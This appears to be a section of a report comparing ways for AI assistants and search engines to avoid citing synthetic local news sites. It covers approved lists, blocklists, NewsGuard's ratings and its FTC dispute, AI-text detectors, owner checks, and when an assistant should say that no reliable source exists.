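The simplest way for a search engine or assistant to use information about publishers is to keep a list. A blocklist excludes the sites on it and admits all others, while an approved list admits only the sites on it. Nobody has examined most synthetic newsrooms in their first weeks, so a blocklist admits them and an approved list excludes them.

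Blocklists are always out of date. Jean-Marc Manach's list of French sites is more than five times as long as NewsGuard's tracker, so a search engine that blocked everything NewsGuard had found would still miss most of the sites on his list. Blocking by owner would catch more sites than blocking by address, since a few hundred publishers launched most of the sites he listed, but somebody has to identify the owners first.

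On 23 June 2026, NewsGuard launched NewsGuard AI, a $6-a-month chatbot that answers only from an approved list of about 12,000 sources, a third of the 36,000 the company has rated (NewsGuard, 2026). The list includes local news start-ups, one-person sites and local government websites. NewsGuard promises that sites posing as local news will not appear in the chatbot's answers. This is believable for new sites, which are left out because they have no rating, but less certain for an approved site that changes owners, as Silicon Canals did. A chatbot with Silicon Canals on its list would have kept citing it until a reviewer checked it again.

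An assistant may still misreport an approved source. A BBC/EBU study in 18 countries found a significant problem in 45 percent of responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. That figure includes serious faults of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many of the faulty responses began with a good source.

### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI doesn't limit ChatGPT to approved sites, and its *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. It advises users to open the cited page, check its date and use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. This leaves the last check to users, who may know less about the publisher than OpenAI could find out.

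OpenAI also licenses articles from some publishers. By January 2025, its partners included News Corp, The Atlantic and Condé Nast, according to OpenAI. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added Folha de S.Paulo and UOL, its first media partners in Brazil. WAN-IFRA's *OpenAI's 2026* (2026) quotes the company's Varun Shetty describing search answers "grounded in information from high-quality trusted publishers". That may be true of many answers, but it can't be true of the search as a whole, which is open to any public website.

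It is unclear how much a licence helps a publisher's ranking. When ChatGPT search launched, OpenAI's Adam Fry said partners "won't be automatically given higher priority". Alex Mahadevan tested it for Poynter (2024) on 1 November and found that only 32 of the first 100 links came from outside OpenAI's partners, and those 32 included Wikipedia and both presidential candidates' websites. When he asked about St. Petersburg, Orlando and Miami, he got the New York Post and two real estate blogs, but none of Florida's largest newspapers.

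These results come from one person's searches on one day. Two of the missing newspapers were suing OpenAI, and Poynter owns a third. But a later analysis of British news by IPPR, a London think tank, points the same way. *Revealed* (2026) found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. IPPR blames unclear rules under which AI companies pay some outlets, use others for free and leave out those that block them. These reasons have little to do with an outlet's reliability.

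A licensing deal is fair evidence that a publisher exists, because somebody had to negotiate and sign a contract. It doesn't prove that the journalism is good, as Microsoft's deal with BNN Breaking showed, and most small outlets will never be offered one. According to Press Gazette, Shetty told publishers that OpenAI had started with the countries where people used ChatGPT most and looked for "at least a few trusted quality publishers" in each, so a small-town weekly is unlikely to be chosen.

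Google has no separate entry test for its AI answers, according to its *AI features and your website*. It does let users choose Preferred Sources. According to 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources*, a chosen site gets a "Preferred" badge if it is already among an AI answer's links, and Google is working on using the choices to rank sources as well. Users had picked more than 345,000 different sites, up from nearly 90,000 reported in Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*. Google also highlights links from publications a user subscribes to, according to its *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*.

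These features suit a small newspaper better than licensing does, because the paper needs only its own readers to choose it. But the badge shows that a reader chose the source, not that anyone checked the publisher, so someone fooled by Prism's invented reporters could choose Prism. The badge also doesn't help a newcomer to the town who hasn't chosen any local source.

### NewsGuard's labels in ChatGPT and Gemini

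On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its reliability ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". NewsGuard did this by upgrading its own browser extension. The announcement describes no role for OpenAI or Google, although its headline could give the impression that they had adopted the ratings.

NewsGuard's browser extension adds a trust score out of 100 beside each source cited by ChatGPT or Gemini that NewsGuard has rated, with access to a "Nutrition Label" that explains the score. If ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, for example, the user sees a score of 15 and advice to "proceed with maximum caution". Only paying subscribers and people on the two-week free trial see the scores, and presumably they don't see them in the ChatGPT phone app, where a browser extension has no effect.

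The extension shows the score after the assistant has chosen its sources and written its answer, so the score can't improve either. Readers who look at the citations can still get a warning, which chatbots almost never gave in NewsGuard's election audit. NewsGuard says the extension covers more than 13,000 sites, but a newsroom that went online last week probably isn't among them. Some readers will take a missing score to mean that nothing is wrong.

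An assistant can also discuss a source's credibility in its answer, where every user will see it. Mike Caulfield, an expert on information literacy, told NPR that he appreciates this and now often prefers chatbots and Google's AI Mode to traditional search for finding sources on unfamiliar subjects. But chatbots discuss credibility only some of the time, and they need information about the publisher to do it well.

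### Objections to private ratings

NewsGuard has a stronger commercial interest in its audits now that it sells a rival chatbot. In May, it announced that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79 percent of the time. Six weeks later, when announcing the launch of its own chatbot, it reported a rate of 35 percent for the top 11 models. This matches the figure NewsGuard (2025) had published the previous September. It may come from a newer audit, but the launch announcement doesn't include the date, which buyers would want when comparing products.

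The political objection to NewsGuard's ratings is that they favour the left. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, now chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. He later added that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a "free pass".

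NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) answers that its analysts apply the same nine apolitical criteria to every site and publish each site's comments with its rating. It says Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than the Daily Kos. It adds that the left-wing site Consortium News sued NewsGuard for defamation and lost.

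The three pairs of outlets NewsGuard chose disprove the claim that left-leaning outlets always score higher, but they can't rule out a smaller bias across thousands of ratings. Comparing average scores wouldn't show whether the ratings are biased either, because outlets on one side might publish more errors. A fair test would have people apply the nine criteria to samples of an outlet's articles without knowing its name, then compare their scores with NewsGuard's.

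On 20 May 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, covering its methods, ratings, customers and journalistic materials since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. It said in its petition that its legal costs had exceeded 28 percent of its revenue from the advertising service under investigation.

In September 2025 the FTC also approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on condition that the merged company not use services that judge news outlets by "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". According to the petition, the FTC revised the condition after Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, complained that the draft did not cover NewsGuard.

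Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, rejected the charge of retaliation. He wrote that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had unlawfully agreed to withhold advertising using shared lists of unsuitable publishers, and that the demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 outstanding. He said his earlier statements reflected enforcement priorities, and that NewsGuard had not shown any change in what it published. The number of demands is a reasonable point in the FTC's favour. But the order is the FTC's position, not an independent finding, because Ferguson was ruling on what his own remarks proved.

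NewsGuard had sued the FTC in February 2026. Its lawyers at the free-speech group FIRE argue that the FTC retaliated against NewsGuard for its perceived viewpoints, ran an unjustified and burdensome investigation, and used the merger condition to cut it off from customers. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC withdrew its demand in April, saying that a settlement with the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis had made it unnecessary. The settlement barred the groups from directing clients' money by such judgments unless an advertiser explicitly asked. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made the harm worse.

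Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, according to one of its lawyers. NewsGuard appealed. The appeal judges heard the case on 6 October 2026 and questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They do not seem to have ruled. Havas, the last of the six big agency groups, has since accepted a similar order, according to the FTC.

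These orders bind advertising agencies and don't stop OpenAI or Google from licensing ratings. The FTC's theory concerns competitors that agree on common standards, not a company that chooses its own sources. Still, an AI company that adopted NewsGuard's list could expect political attention. Relying on one rater also has a practical risk, because if every assistant used the same list, an honest outlet with a mistaken low score would disappear from all of them at once.

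### Filtering with AI-text detectors

A detector doesn't need a list and can examine a site the day it launches. Suppose an assistant can search a million pages, 160,000 of them written by AI, and drops every page the detector flags. At the rates in Allaham and Diakopoulos's citation audit, the detector would miss 31.4 percent of the AI-written pages and wrongly flag one in 10,000 human-written pages.

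| Pages | AI-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 160,000 | 840,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dropped | 109,760 | 84 | 109,844 |
| Remaining | 50,240 | 839,916 | 890,156 |

The filter lets through about 50,000 AI-written pages and reduces their share from 16 percent to 5.6 percent. It wrongly drops only 84 human-written pages. Even so, the assistant shouldn't ban a whole site over one flagged page. A newsroom that publishes 1,000 human-written articles a year would have a

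1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

or nearly 10 percent chance of at least one false flag each year, if the errors were independent. Requiring two flags would cut that to about 0.5 percent.

Even a detector that never made a mistake would drop all 160,000 AI-written pages, including those from newspapers and journals whose editors answer for them. NewsGuard says that many legitimate outlets use AI to help with their reporting. If a quarter of the AI-written pages came from such publishers, the detector would drop 40,000 pages that someone is accountable for. It would also keep every page that people wrote for sites with hidden owners, which would be another 8,400 pages if those made up one percent of the human-written total. Both proportions are invented, but they show that a detector could identify AI writing perfectly and still misjudge 48,400 pages when the aim is to find accountable publishers.

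A detector is therefore more useful for choosing which sites a person should examine, which is roughly how NewsGuard uses Pangram.

### Owners, original reporting and confirmation

An assistant's developer could ask each news site for a legal owner and a working contact, then write to the contact and telephone the editor. Outlet certification could replace some of this work if someone outside the newsroom had checked the outlet's claims. We News would have failed this check because the first email bounced. Brown Brothers Media, whose owners were public, would have passed, so developers also need to examine the articles.

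To check for original reporting, software can compare articles on the same event, find the earliest and identify which ones add interviews or documents. Google has a related feature, a "Highly Cited" label for articles that other publishers often refer to. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overviews Add Preferred Sources & New Carousel* reports that Google will also indicate when an article explicitly refers to such a source. That could lead readers from a rewrite back to the original, but only if the rewrite credits it, which Prism sometimes fails to do. A good story that no other outlet has picked up can't be highly cited, and a link farm can cite its own articles repeatedly.

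An assistant that required independent confirmation would not have repeated the invented reopening date for the Mill Street bridge, provided that it didn't count copies of the same story as confirmation. But it would also have held back a true story that only one local reporter had found. For most such stories, the assistant could repeat the report, name the newspaper, and say that it is the only source. It should still require independent confirmation before repeating an accusation against a private person.

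### When to say that no reliable source exists

Assistants have sometimes answered from a poor source when they should have declined. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Misrepresents Publisher Content* describes a 2024 case in which ChatGPT cited a plagiarised copy of a New York Times article.

Declining has a cost too, since the user goes without an answer that may have been right. Let p be the chance that the answer is true, b the benefit of a true answer and h the harm of a false one. Answering is worthwhile when

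p > h / (b + h)

If a false reopening date does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the assistant should be more than 80 percent sure of a date before giving it. The surprising story from the earlier example is only 69 percent likely to be true after two independent reports, so the assistant would need a third, which would raise the probability to 87 percent. A mistake about a restaurant's opening hours does little harm, so one decent source could be enough.

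The assistant can still give the part of an answer it is sure of. For example, "The bridge is closed, and I found no reliable reopening date" is better than refusing to answer or giving an unreliable date in March.

### The cost to small outlets

The table shows how the methods would treat an honest local paper that started this year, a new synthetic newsroom, and a respected title whose new owner has replaced the staff with invented writers.

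| Method | New honest paper | New synthetic newsroom | Old title, invented staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Stays in | Stays in until somebody lists it | Stays in until somebody lists it |
| Approved list | Drops out until a reviewer approves it | Drops out | Stays in until a reviewer looks again |
| Preference for licensed publishers | Ranks lower | Ranks lower | Keeps any advantage while the licence lasts |
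| Ratings beside citations | Has no score | Has no score | Keeps its old score until a new review |
| AI-text detector | Stays in if people write it | Drops out if the detector catches it | Drops out if the detector catches it |
| Owner check | Stays in if the owner replies | Drops out if nobody replies | Probably stays in |
| Check for original reporting | Stays in | Drops out if it copies | Drops out if it copies |
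| Independent confirmation | Loses its exclusive stories | Loses its invented details | Loses its invented details |

Of these methods, only an approved list reliably blocks a synthetic newsroom on its first day, but it also blocks honest new papers. The 12,000 sources behind NewsGuard AI could cover at most 3.5 percent of the 345,000 sites that Google's users have chosen. Many of those sites don't publish news, but some of the rest must be small local outlets that no rater has examined.

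Suppose the approved list for the town with the closed bridge includes the county's website but not the newspaper. The assistant would correctly say that the bridge is closed, but it wouldn't mention the cracks that inspectors found. If someone asked whether the county had ignored earlier warnings, the county would be the only source on its own conduct. A strict list can do the most damage where there is only one reporter, because no other outlet can supply what that reporter found. The exclusion could also last, since a newspaper that assistants never cite has a harder time gaining the readers and links that would bring it to a rater's attention.

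A developer could reduce this problem by admitting unlisted sites on probation. The assistant would name the site in its answer, say when no other source confirmed the story, and not repeat accusations against a private person if the site was the only source. Meanwhile, an employee would trace the owner and speak to an editor. At two hours per outlet, checking all 1,213 local newspaper websites in Northwestern University's 2024 count would take one person about 60 working weeks, a small expense for a company the size of Google. That count leaves out the digital start-ups that need the check most, and the employee would have to repeat the check whenever a paper changed owners.
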